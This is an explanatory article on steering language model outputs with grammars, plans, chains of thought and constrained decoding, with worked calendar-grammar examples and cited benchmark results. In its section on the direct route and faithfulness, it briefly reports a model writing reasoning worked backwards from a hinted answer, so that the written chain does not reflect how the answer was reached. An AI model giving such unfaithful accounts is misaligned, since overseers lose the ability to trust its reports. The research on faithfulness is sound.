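# Controlling Language Model Outputs Through Grammars, Plans and Other Intermediate Structures

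## What an intermediate structure is and how it can bind the output

An intermediate structure is an explicit form that comes between a request to a language model and the model's final output, such as a grammar, an outline, a marking rubric, a short program or a passage of reasoning. The model may write it as a first step, or a person or another program may supply it. People use such structures because they are often easier to check than the final output, and because they hope that controlling the structure will also control the output. Whether it does depends on how the two are connected, and the possible connections follow from how language models produce text.

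### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score u for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(token i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Software then picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or a random one weighted by the probabilities (sampling), and adds it to the text. The model runs again on the longer text. If "all" was picked, the most probable next token is "the", at 0.77.

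Every token a language model produces becomes input for the next one. Having the model write a plan before an essay can therefore help, because the plan becomes part of the text that shapes each new word. But the request is also part of that text, and nothing in the procedure makes the model use the plan rather than the request.

A language model can plan ahead even though it writes one token at a time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The researchers found internal activity representing rhymes such as "rabbit" before Claude began the second line. When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", Claude wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. A model can therefore have a plan that it never writes down, and a plan that it does write down may not match its internal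 one. Of the two, only the written plan counts as an intermediate structure.

### Grammars, plans and chains of thought

A grammar is a set of rewriting rules that defines which strings are well formed. Programmers usually write it in Backus-Naur Form (BNF). Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Grammar Prompting for Domain-Specific Language Generation with Large Language Models*, use a calendar assistant as their example, and a cut-down version of its grammar looks like this:

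```
event      ::= "CreateEvent(" constraint ")" | "QueryEvent(" constraint ")"
constraint ::= "(start_?" date time ")"
date       ::= "Wednesday" | "Monday"
time       ::= "NumberAM(" number ")" | "NumberPM(" number ")"
number     ::= ("0".."9")+
```

The sign "::=" means "can become", the vertical bar separates alternatives, and text in quotation marks stays as it is. The last rule allows any run of digits. Starting from "event" and replacing names until none remain can produce `CreateEvent((start_? Wednesday NumberPM(3)))`. No sequence of replacements produces `CreateEvent(Wednesday)`, so that string is ungrammatical. The grammar does not check whether a program matches the user's request. If the user asked for Wednesday, a program that books Monday is still grammatical.

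A plan states, in order, what the output will contain or which steps an agent will take. An agent is a language model that acts in steps by calling tools and reading the results. In *Step-by-Step*, Moryossef, Goldberg and Dagan (2019) start from the facts that John's birthplace is London and his employer is IBM. One plan puts both facts in a single sentence, birthplace first, and yields "John, who was born in London, works for IBM." Another puts them in two sentences, employer first, and yields "John works for IBM. John was born in London." Moryossef and colleagues count twelve possible arrangements of these two facts. An agent's plan looks more like a list of commands. For a robot whose user wants a snack other than fruit, it might be: find an energy bar, pick it up, find the user, put it down.

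A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. In the standard example, from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a model was asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when prompted for the answer alone. When the prompt included a similar problem with its working written out, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

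### Planning first, wording second

The idea of settling content before wording is much older than large language models. In *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation*, Gatt and Krahmer (2018) trace it at least to Thompson in 1977, who separated strategy (what to say) from tactics (how to say it). McKeown's 1985 system ordered its content using hand-written schemata. By 1994, Reiter described a pipeline as the field's common practice. A text planner selected and ordered the facts, a sentence planner grouped them into sentences and chose words, and a final module applied the rules of syntax. In Gatt and Krahmer's running example, a program for neonatal intensive care takes a baby's heart-rate signal, picks out three brief drops, puts them in order of time, and only then builds a sentence about them.

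Even in these hand-built systems, a good plan did not guarantee a good text. In 1991, Meteer called mismatches between the stages the "generation gap". For instance, a planner might choose a sentence order that turned out to be ambiguous once the words were in place.

Neural systems then dropped the division and learned to go from facts to text in one step. Moryossef and colleagues observed that the results were fluent, but that the networks omitted, repeated or invented facts and gave users no control over the structure. They brought back the planner as an ordinary symbolic program and left only the wording to a network. A follow-up, *Improving Quality and Efficiency in Plan-based Neural Data-to-Text Generation* (2019), calls the planning stage "completely verifiable" because each plan holds all the input facts and no others. That guarantee doesn't cover the final text, since the network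 could still make mistakes when putting the plan into words. Unlike in most later systems, the wording network received only the plan, so the plan was its only source of information about John. A chatbot that writes an outline and then an essay can still draw on the original request when writing the essay.

Chain-of-thought prompting was developed for a different reason, to get more problems right. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) mentions a forerunner, the "scratchpads" on which Nye and colleagues had models write intermediate computations. Wei and colleagues needed no extra training. They placed eight worked examples in the prompt, each with a question, a chain of thought and an answer. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, this more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models. Models of the time with far fewer than 100 billion parameters gained nothing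 and wrote fluent but illogical chains. The examples soon became optional. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the instruction "Let's think step by step" is enough to make a model write a chain of thought.

Wei and colleagues also checked whether the order matters. When the model gave its answer before its reasoning, it did about as well as with no reasoning, and replacing the reasoning with a row of dots did not help either. So the written steps helped, at least on average over a benchmark. That average does not show whether the answer to a particular problem came from the steps above it. The researchers described the chain as a possible account of how the model reached its answer, and left the full account of the computation as an open question.

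### Three ways to bind the output

The weakest way to bind the output is to leave the structure in the context as text. The structure then shifts the probabilities of later tokens, as any other text would. Adding an instruction to follow the structure does not guarantee that the output will, because the instruction is also only text.

The structure binds the output more tightly when the decoder enforces it as a constraint. In constrained decoding, the ordinary software that picks the next token blocks every token that would break a given grammar or schema (a template of field names and permitted values). Under the calendar grammar, for example, only "Wednesday" or "Monday" can follow `(start_?`. *OmniStruct* (2025) points out that the result is valid even if the model would not have kept to the format on its own. Constrained decoding guarantees only the form of the output, so a wrong date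 can still get through if it fits the grammar.

The structure can also serve as input to a program that computes the result. In *Logic-LM* (2023), a language model translates a logic problem into a symbolic language, and a deterministic solver derives the answer from the translation alone. The answer follows by rule from the translation, even if the translation misstates the original problem. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) divides the work in the same way but adds a way to relax the logical constraints, partly because models still make mistakes in translation.

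In an agent, the executor, which is the program that turns a plan into actions, determines how the plan binds the output. If the executor fixes the order of steps in code, they run in that order even if the model would have generated a different one. Otherwise, the plan is just text in the context, and the model may or may not follow it.

A structure can bind the output in more than one way at once. Wang and colleagues have the model write a small grammar for each request. The grammar stays in the context while the model writes the program, and the decoder can also enforce it. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) describes a less deliberate overlap. The decoder treats the field names in a schema as fixed strings, but they can also work as instructions because the model processes them as words.

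### The direct route

In a causal diagram, one arrow runs from the request to the structure and another from the structure to the output. If a solver computes the answer, these may be the only arrows. If a language model writes the answer, a third arrow runs directly from the request to the output, because the request is still in the model's context.

*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) sorts the possible links between instruction, chain of thought and answer into four patterns:

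- In a causal chain, the instruction shapes the reasoning, and the reasoning alone settles the answer to the question.
- With a common cause, the instruction produces both the reasoning and the answer, and no link runs between them.
- Full connection has every arrow, and is the pattern that a model generating from left to right takes on by default.
- In isolation, the answer depends on neither the instruction nor the reasoning, and comes straight from the question or from chance.

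*Correlation or Causation* (2025) uses the same four patterns to analyse newer reasoning models. It describes the chain of thought in the common-cause pattern as closer to an explanation of what the model already held than to reasoning.

These patterns can look exactly alike from the outside, as a grading example from *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) shows. A student has explained why each further electron takes more energy to remove from a silicon atom. The model Qwen-3 8B has to mark eight rubric statements True or False and then give a grade equal to the number marked True. It marked seven True and wrote a grade of 7.

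The text alone does not show whether the grade came from the rubric, because the model could have judged the student's answer good with one flaw and written 7 whatever the rubric held. To find out, the researchers made an intervention, which is a deliberate edit to the structure with the request unchanged. They switched one statement in the rubric from True to False, left the student's answer alone, and had the model write only the grade. Counting the true statements would now give 6, while grading directly from the student's answer would still give 7. The model wrote 6, so in this instance the grade did follow the rubric. Across twelve models and four tasks, the output often did not follow the structure. If the model had written 7, the reason would have been unclear, because it could have ignored the rubric or tried to count and miscounted. The researchers therefore also ran a version in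 which an external tool did the counting.

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, put the two routes into numbers. They take a question, such as whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and a close variant that asks about Neptune, and collect a chain of thought for each. Write Y₀₀ for the correctness of the answer when the model gets the original question with its own reasoning, Y₀₁ when it gets the original question with the variant's reasoning, and Y₁₀ when it gets the variant question with the original reasoning. Then:

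indirect effect = E[Y₀₀ − Y₀₁]  direct effect = E[Y₀₀ − Y₁₀]

where E is the average over many questions. If the Neptune reasoning, which stresses that both are sea gods, tips the Vulcan question from "no" to "yes", the answer depends on the reasoning, and this raises the indirect effect. A large direct effect means that the model leans on the question itself. Both routes can be busy at once, and the balance shifts between models: on GSM8K the indirect and direct effects were about 56 and 1 points for ChatGPT, but 21 and 30 for the more capable GPT-4. Later models show no settled pattern either. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) planted hints to the answer in the prompt, and found that the direct effect usually dominated with one kind of hint and the indirect effect with another.

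Anthropic's researchers observed the direct route in Claude's internal computation. When given a hard calculation and a hint about its result, Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hinted number to find steps that would lead to it, even though it wrote the steps before the answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge relies on a model's explanation of why it predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind to receive. They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, and that people cannot judge it by reading an explanation, because anyone who already knew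 how the model reasoned would not need one. Faithfulness remains hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers still rely on indirect proxies, whose results can vary with the task and the model.

For a structure that precedes the output, Somov and colleagues adopt a more testable definition of faithfulness, the degree to which the output causally depends on the structure rather than merely agreeing with it. Researchers can probe this dependence by intervening on the structure, without looking inside the network.

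### Reading, editing and obeying

People may want to read an intermediate structure, edit it, or have the output conform to it, and each use has different requirements.

Reading an intermediate structure requires the least when the reader only wants to catch mistakes in the structure itself. A reader can see that an outline is missing a section whether or not the model goes on to use the outline. If the reader wants to learn from the structure how the output was produced, the structure must also be faithful.

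For editing to work, a change to the intermediate structure must carry through to the output. Moryossef and colleagues suggested that users could limit the number of sentences, choose which facts come first, or supply their own complete plan. In a second example from Somov and colleagues, the model marked four rubric statements True for a student who had earned only two according to the reference marking. It then wrote a grade of 6, which did not match even its own faulty rubric. When the researchers put in the correct rubric, the model changed the grade to 2, as a teacher who overrides a rubric would expect.

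An output can obey a structure that didn't cause it. An essay can match its outline simply because both suit the request, so the match doesn't show what would happen to the essay if the outline changed. An output can also obey a structure that nobody can read. A decoder enforces a grammar of several hundred rules as strictly as one of five. With a program for a logic solver, the output obeys strictly and responds to every meaningful edit, but only people who know the notation can read the program or edit it. Anyone can follow a chain of thought in plain English and correct a line, but the answer may not change as a result.

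## Asking the model to write a grammar before the program

A domain-specific language (DSL) is a small formal language made for one job, such as managing a calendar or querying a map. Language models are trained on little text in most DSLs, so a few examples in the prompt may not be enough to teach them the syntax. Their training data probably includes many grammars, though, because computer science textbooks use them. Wang and colleagues based grammar prompting on this difference. The model first writes a short grammar for the request, then a program that follows it.

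In preliminary experiments, Wang and colleagues tried the simpler method of pasting the DSL's whole grammar into the prompt and telling the model to use it, but saw no improvement. The full grammar helped a little once the model was also writing its own short grammars, so they kept it in the prompt wherever it was small enough.

### Getting a grammar from a finished program

Each example in the prompt consists of a request, a specialised grammar and a program. A specialised grammar contains only some of the rules of the full grammar. For the calendar assistant, one example request is "find the meeting on Wednesday with Bob and Carol", and its grammar and program are:

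```
event      ::= "QueryEvent(" constraint ")"
constraint ::= "(&" constraint constraint ")"
             | "(start_?" date ")"
             | "(attendee_?" attendee attendee ")"
date       ::= "Wednesday"
attendee   ::= "Bob" | "Carol"
```

QueryEvent(& (start_? Wednesday)(attendee_? Bob Carol))
```

The researchers build this grammar automatically by parsing the existing program with the full grammar and keeping only the rules that produce it. Here `CreateEvent`, Monday and all the times of day disappear, and a rule that allowed any number of attendees becomes one that takes exactly two. Chain-of-thought examples, by contrast, usually need a person to write out the reasoning.

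Write y for the program, G[y] for its grammar and L(G[y]) for the set of all strings that the grammar permits. The grammar is minimal if

y ∈ L(G[y]), and y ∉ L(G[y] \ {r}) for every rule r in G[y].

In words, the grammar can produce the program, but no longer can if it loses any one rule.

### Predicting the grammar, then the program

A new request, such as "Add meeting with Jean's manager on Wednesday at 3PM", has no program to parse yet. The model has to predict the grammar first:

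Ĝ = argmax P(G′ | x, examples), over all G′ ⊆ G

ŷ = argmax P(y | Ĝ, x, examples), over all y ∈ L(Ĝ)

Here x is the request, G is the full grammar, and argmax means the most probable candidate, which the software finds only approximately. For the meeting with Jean's manager, the model should write:

```
event      ::= "CreateEvent(" constraint ")"
constraint ::= "(&" constraint constraint ")"
             | "(start_?" date time ")"
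             | "(attendee_?" attendee ")"
date       ::= "Wednesday"
time       ::= "NumberPM(3)"
attendee   ::= "FindManager(" attendee ")" | "Jean"
```

CreateEvent(& (start_? Wednesday NumberPM(3))(attendee_? FindManager(Jean)))
```

The request x appears in both formulas, so the model can write the program from the request alone unless something enforces the grammar.

### Correcting a draft with a parser

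Blocking forbidden tokens one at a time was too expensive for Wang and colleagues, who could reach their model only through an online interface and would have had to resend the whole prompt at each step. They used an Earley parser instead, an algorithm that reads a string from left to right and tracks what the grammar allows next. Their loop works as follows:

1. The model drafts the whole program.
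2. The parser checks the draft against the predicted grammar and accepts it if it fits.
3. If the draft does not fit, the parser keeps the longest valid beginning and lists the pieces that could come next.
4. The model scores those pieces, and the software adds the most probable one to the valid beginning.
5. The model drafts the rest from there, and the parser checks again.

Suppose the model's draft ends in `(attendee_? Jean's Manager))`. The parser keeps the text up to `(attendee_?` and lists `Jean` and `FindManager(` as possible continuations. The model picks `FindManager(` and continues from there. The researchers ran a similar loop on the model's grammar to make sure it used only rules from the full grammar. With both checks, each request took about three calls to the model instead of one.

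Token-blocking software of the time was poorly suited to grammars that change with every request. According to *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), some programs needed more than half an hour to prepare for a new grammar, and some took more than a second per token. The paper's own system prepares about 18 times faster than a comparable earlier one.

The grammar for the meeting with Jean's manager permits wrong programs as well as the right one, such as:

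- `CreateEvent((start_? Wednesday NumberPM(3)))` books the right time but invites nobody.
- `CreateEvent(& (start_? Wednesday NumberPM(3))(attendee_? Jean))` invites Jean instead of the manager.
- `CreateEvent(& (start_? Wednesday NumberPM(3))(attendee_? FindManager(FindManager(Jean))))` invites the manager's manager.

Since `FindManager` can contain itself any number of times, the grammar permits infinitely many programs, and nearly all of them are wrong. It lists the parts but mostly leaves open how to combine them. Enforcing the grammar can also rule out the right answer. If the model had put "Monday" in the grammar as the only date, the parser would have rejected the correct program.

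### Results with Codex

The main experiments used Codex, a model OpenAI has since retired, so the scores are of historical interest. The tasks came from GeoQuery (questions about US geography), SMCalFlow (calendar requests) and Overnight-Blocks (questions about a toy world of blocks). The prompts held 16 examples for SMCalFlow and 32 for each of the other two. In the table, "program" is the percentage of programs that matched the reference, and "result" is the percentage that gave the same result when run.

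| Method | GeoQuery program | GeoQuery result | SMCalFlow program | Overnight program | Overnight result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 60.7 | 81.5 | 46.4 | 29.3 | 54.7 |
| Standard prompting, full grammar enforced | 61.1 | 81.8 | 49.2 | 29.3 | 54.7 |
| Grammar prompting | 67.1 | 87.5 | 50.8 | 34.8 | 57.4 |
| Grammar prompting, both constraints enforced | 69.6 | 88.9 | 52.4 | 37.6 | 60.9 |
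| Oracle grammar, not enforced | 95.7 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 73.9 | 94.2 |

On GeoQuery, having the model write a grammar first added 6.4 points to program accuracy, and enforcing its constraints added another 2.5. Enforcing the full grammar on ordinary prompting, which corrects only syntax, added just 0.4 points. The evidence that writing a grammar helps more than correcting syntax is weaker on SMCalFlow. Ordinary prompting with the full grammar enforced came within 1.6 points of grammar prompting without enforcement, a difference of about six requests out of 360.

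As another baseline, Wang and colleagues had the model write the program's full derivation tree, which shows how every rule applies and so contains more information than the list of rules. This method scored 58.6% on GeoQuery, below even standard prompting. They took this as a possible sign that the grammar works as a plan, and that committing to the rules before writing the program helps. But the trees are also long and full of brackets, so they may just have been harder for the model to write.

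Grammar prompting made the biggest difference when the examples didn't cover what the request needed. In one GeoQuery test, the researchers removed every example that used any of eight functions, such as `count` and `smallest`, but still listed those functions in the full grammar in the prompt. On questions that needed them, standard prompting got the right result 63.3% of the time and grammar prompting 90.8%. When the software instead picked the most relevant examples from a pool of 560, standard prompting reached 96.8% on GeoQuery and grammar prompting 97.9%. The method gave no improvement for SQL and regular expressions, which the models knew well from training.

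Other models of the time mostly benefited too, though the researchers tested them on only 100 examples per benchmark. On GeoQuery, GPT-4 rose from 85% to 98%, while Google's PaLM 2-L fell from 90% to 87%.

### What the oracle grammar shows

An oracle structure is a correct one that researchers derive from the known answer and give to the model, in this case the minimal grammar of the reference program. When Codex got this grammar in place of its own, program accuracy on GeoQuery rose from 67.1% to 95.7%, which removed almost nine-tenths of the errors, even though the decoder did not enforce the grammar. This suggests, but does not establish, that a person could correct the program by correcting the grammar.

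But the researchers made each oracle grammar by parsing the answer. One example in the GeoQuery prompt asks which states border Hawaii, and its grammar comes from the same procedure:

```
query       ::= "answer(" answer_type ")"
answer_type ::= state
state       ::= "state(" state ")"
              | "next_to_2(" state ")"
              | "stateid('" STATENAME "')"
STATENAME   ::= "hawaii"
```

answer(state(next_to_2(stateid('hawaii'))))
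```

Every word of the program is already in the grammar. If the model uses each alternative once, only two programs are possible, one with `state` outside `next_to_2` and one with it inside. The grammar also lists the alternatives in the order the program uses them, so a model could score well by copying them from top to bottom without treating them as rules.

The oracle test also can't separate the influence of the grammar from that of the request, because both specify the same program. A sharper test would be an intervention like the one on the grading rubric, leaving "Wednesday" in the request and changing the only date in the grammar to Monday. The program would have to use Monday if the grammar were enforced, but otherwise the model might follow either the request or the grammar.

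Even a correct grammar does not fully determine the program. On SMCalFlow, one program in five still failed to match the reference, although some may have been equivalent. On Overnight, only 73.9% of programs matched, but 94.2% gave the right result, so most of the programs that didn't match reached the same answer in a different way.

The oracle grammar is hard for a person who wants to control the program to write. They would need to know which functions the right program uses, and anyone who knows that could nearly write the program. Catching a coarse mistake in a grammar is easier. Someone who asked for 3PM can see that `NumberPM(4)` is wrong without knowing how the rest fits together.

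### Molecules and plans

Wang and colleagues also used grammar prompting to generate molecules, a task in which the model has no specific request to work from. GPT-3.5 saw 11 or 32 molecules from an industrial class, written in SMILES (a text notation for chemical structures), each with its specialised grammar, and then had to generate new members of the class. For chain extenders, one of the three classes, the share of chemically valid outputs rose from 60.3% with standard prompting to 96.3%, and the share that belonged to the class from 55.7% to 94.0%. Gains for the other two classes were smaller. Wang and colleagues did not enforce the grammar in these tests. Enforcing it made more of the molecules valid, but they were less varied and scored worse on how readily chemists could make them.

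In the planning experiments, a conventional search program also used the grammar. The tasks included stacking blocks and moving crates between depots. GPT-3.5 wrote a grammar listing the actions and objects it predicted a task would need, then wrote a plan. The search program started from that plan and considered only the listed actions. This combination solved 80% of the crate tasks, compared with 60% for the best competing method and 40% for the search program without a language model. The test had only ten crate tasks, so the lead over the best competing method was two tasks.

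The researchers had at first also limited the search to the listed objects. This helped only with the blocks and was too restrictive elsewhere, so they let the search use any object. When a program strictly enforces a structure, it can't use anything the model wrongly leaves out.

### Newer models and unfamiliar grammars

Models have improved a great deal since Codex, but they can still barely write some programming languages. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models on FORM, a language for symbolic algebra. On one benchmark, no model, including the 756-billion-parameter GLM-5.2, wrote a valid program without documentation in the prompt. On another, with problems closer to generic symbolic programming, GLM-5.3 completed 46.9% of them without documentation.

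Putting the rules in the prompt works for some languages and fails for others. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 documentation for deliberately strange languages, including Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. In the rarest languages, 70–100% of its programs failed before they could run. *Anka* (2025) introduced a language designed for models to write, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and older model, learned it from the prompt alone. Its Anka programs parsed 99.9% of the time and were correct 95.8% of the time, while its Python programs were correct 91.2% of the time. A language's design may therefore matter as much as the model's strength.

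In *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs*, Li, Chen and Yu (2026) directly measured how well models follow a grammar they have never seen. They invented languages for a robot on a grid, replaced the keywords with nonsense such as `v_takv`, and put the grammar in the prompt. Ten models had to translate instructions into these languages, with loops and conditions nested up to ten levels deep. The table shows, for four of the models, the percentage of programs that parsed, that left the robot in the right final state, and that had exactly the intended structure.

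| Model | Parsed | Right final state | Exact structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.5 | 60.0 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.0 | 60.5 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.0 | 34.5 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.0 | 16.0 | 10.0 |

More than half of GPT-5.2's grammatical programs left the robot in the wrong state. The test in the last column is strict, because a model fails if it writes 7 where the instructions say "3 plus 4", even though the robot does the same thing.

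Deep nesting lowered performance the most. For MiMo-V2-Flash, the model that Li and colleagues studied most closely, the share of programs that parsed fell from 42.0% at two levels of nesting to 10.0% at twenty. Without written reasoning, only 9.5% parsed even at two levels. Li and colleagues also argue that models rely on familiar keywords instead of applying the grammar's rules, but the evidence is thin, since ordinary English keywords raised the share that parsed only from 21.5% to 24.5%. All ten models date from 2025, and stronger ones have come out since. They also received the full grammar and did not first write a specialised one, so the results do not show whether grammar prompting would have helped them.

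The gap between grammatical and correct programs also appears in languages that people use at work. *DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 18 DSLs, leaving out the closed models from the leading American companies. On average, 31.4% of programs passed the syntax check and 11.6% did what the task required. Better instructions and examples in the prompt raised the share of correct programs by only 2.4 points. On five of the languages, the researchers also retrieved documentation and had the model repair its program using feedback from the checker, which added 16.3 points.

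A common error is using a name that doesn't exist. An ordinary SQL grammar accepts any word as a column name, so a query for a missing column is still grammatical. In *Decode-Time Grammars*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a very small model 60 database questions. Listing the table's real columns in the prompt raised the share of correct results from 70.0% to 93.3% and cut invented columns from 11 to 4. A specialised grammar gives the model a similar list. Without enforcement, Codex also often guessed sensible-sounding functions that did not exist.

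### Where the full grammar comes from

Grammar prompting assumes that an expert has written the full grammar of the DSL. Many companies' query languages have no public grammar, and models have trouble writing one from scratch. *HyGenar* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 540 tasks that involved inferring a grammar from a few valid and invalid strings, and found their performance lacking.

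*Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (Cheang, Hulette and colleagues, 2026) describes Wang and colleagues' method as the closest to its own. Cheang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write grammars for three commercial query languages. When it worked from the documentation alone, only 2–23% of the queries its grammars rejected were actually invalid. For an agent that could test and revise its grammars against logs of past queries, the figure was 91–100%. The agent's grammars rarely blocked a valid query, but for two of the languages they let through nearly half of the invalid ones.

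The researchers then used one of the learned grammars to check queries written by six models, and had the models try again when a query failed. More queries ran without an error on eight of ten tasks, but the researchers did not count whether the queries answered the question.

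## Blocking tokens that break a grammar

Wang and colleagues checked each draft after the model had written it. Anyone who runs the decoder can instead enforce a grammar as the model writes, by blocking any token that would break it.

Models do not reliably follow a grammar rule that is only stated in the prompt. Scribner, Vergari and Belle (2026), in *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models*, asked four open models for a short string of correctly nested brackets of two kinds. All four, including the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro, did worse with less common pairs such as `<>` and `{}` than with `()` and `[]`, although the rule is the same.

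### How masking works

Constrained decoding runs a parser alongside the model. For every new token, the software goes through the same steps:

1. The parser keeps a state, which records the rules that are still open at this point in the text.
2. From that state, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a complete valid string.
3. The model computes its usual probabilities for the whole vocabulary.
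4. The software sets the probability of every token outside the permitted set to zero, which is called masking.
5. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one (renormalising), picks a token and updates the parser's state.

The marker that ends the output is permitted only when the text is already a complete string of the grammar.

Suppose the calendar assistant has written `CreateEvent((start_?` and the model gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.5, "Wednesday" 0.3, "Monday" 0.1 and everything else 0.1. The cut-down grammar allows only "Wednesday" and "Monday" here, so masking removes the other options and renormalising raises these two to 0.75 and 0.25, both of which are wrong if the user asked for Tuesday.

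Write y for the text so far and M(y) for the set of permitted tokens. Masking replaces the model's probability P(t | y) for a token t with

P_mask(t | y) = P(t | y) / Σ P(v | y), summing over all v in M(y),

if t is in M(y), and with zero otherwise.

For a flat format, the parser can be a finite-state machine, which stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. For nested brackets, the parser must also track how many are still open and of which kind. It does this with a stack, a list that grows with every opening bracket and shrinks with every closing one.

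### When tokens and grammar symbols don't line up

The second step is the hard one to program. A grammar's basic symbols are units such as keywords, numbers and names. A model's tokens come from a vocabulary made for text in general, so one token may contain half a keyword, or the end of one symbol and the start of the next.

*Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* illustrates the problem with a toy language that has two symbols. B is an "a" followed by one or more b's, and C is an "a" followed by one or more c's. A valid text alternates the two, starting with B and ending with C, as in `abac`. The model's vocabulary consists of six tokens. If it has already written `ab`, the software has to decide as follows:

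| Next token | Text so far | Permitted | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `b` | `abb` | yes | B gets longer |
| `a` | `aba` | yes | the new "a" can become a C |
| `ac` | `abac` | yes | C follows B |
| `ab` | `abab` | no | two Bs in a row |
| `aba` | `ababa` | no | two Bs in a row |
| `c` | `abc` | no | no symbol starts with "c" |

At the start, `aba` is permitted because it completes a B and begins another symbol. But the software must then record that the unfinished symbol has to become a C, and block `b` at the next step.

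A real vocabulary can have more than 100,000 tokens, and testing each one like this at every step would be slow. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* describes a system that does most of the computation in advance. It builds a table that lists, for every token and every state of the lexer (the component that recognises symbols), which sequences of symbols the token could produce. During generation, the system looks up the sequences that the parser can accept and permits the matching tokens. This takes 5 to 32 milliseconds per token. The paper also reports bugs in existing engines, including some that blocked tokens the grammar allows, which can prevent a model from writing the right answer.

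Preparation time still differs a lot between engines. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, timed two of them on 14 JSON schemas. XGrammar, which compiles the schema into a grammar and represents the permitted tokens as a row of bits, took 4 to 8 milliseconds per schema and usually slowed generation by less than 4%. Outlines, which turns the schema into a finite-state machine, took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds on average, depending on the model, and 19.5 seconds at worst. It slowed generation by 9 to 13% on four of the five models.

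Companies that sell access to models offer the same method under names such as "structured outputs". The developer sends a schema with the request, and the provider's servers do the masking. When OpenAI launched its service in 2024, it compiled each new schema on the first request and stored the result for later ones. The service supported only part of the JSON Schema standard.

### What the guarantee covers

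Constrained decoding guarantees a well-formed output if generation finishes and the engine correctly supports everything in the schema. If the model reaches its length limit halfway through, the output is a fragment. The calendar grammar allows numbers of any length, so a model could in principle keep writing digits until it reaches that limit.

The guarantee doesn't cover whether the output is true, relevant or useful. Chavan measured form and content separately for five small models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or calling a function. Both engines made every output valid. The table shows how often outputs were valid without masking, and the average content score with and without it.

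| Model | Valid without masking (%) | Content without masking | Content with XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9 | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6 | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.6 | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini | 92.9 | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Masking helped most when the model produced the right content in the wrong format. On the receipt task, two models wrote prices as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number. Masking forced them to write numbers instead, and those numbers were correct.

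Masking did not help when the model had misunderstood the task. One request called for a web search and then an email. Qwen3-0.6B wrote only the search, but the output was valid because the schema required at least one function call. Llama-3.2-1B under XGrammar made both calls and got full marks, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The scoring checked only that the email had a body, so the content scores in the table are somewhat too high. There were only 14 hand-made tasks, so a difference of 7.1 points in validity amounts to one task.

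A stricter schema would have caught the missing email, by requiring two calls. No schema could have ensured that the email was worth reading.

### How masking changes the odds

Masking can also make a model's output worse, because it checks only the next token. Suppose the only valid strings are Ax and By. The model writes A first with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After A, it writes x with probability 0.01, and after B, it writes y with probability 0.9.

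Both A and B can begin a valid string, so masking doesn't affect the first choice, and the model picks A 60% of the time. After A, the software blocks every token except x, whose probability rises from 0.01 to 1. The output is therefore Ax 60% of the time, or every time with greedy decoding.

Without masking, the model writes Ax with probability 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 and By with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Ax therefore makes up 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.36), or about 1.6%, of the valid strings it writes.

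That figure comes from the model's true distribution conditioned on the grammar. For a complete string w and a grammar G,

P(w | G) = P(w) / Σ P(w′), summing over all w′ in L(G),

if w is in L(G), and zero otherwise. This formula renormalises once, over whole strings, whereas masking renormalises at every step and so forgets how improbable the permitted tokens were.

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in a real model. They asked Mixtral for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, which it writes correctly about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allows only `00000` and five-digit strings that start with 1. The model chose its first digit about evenly, but after a 0 the only valid string left is `00000`, which ends in the wrong digit. Under masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1.

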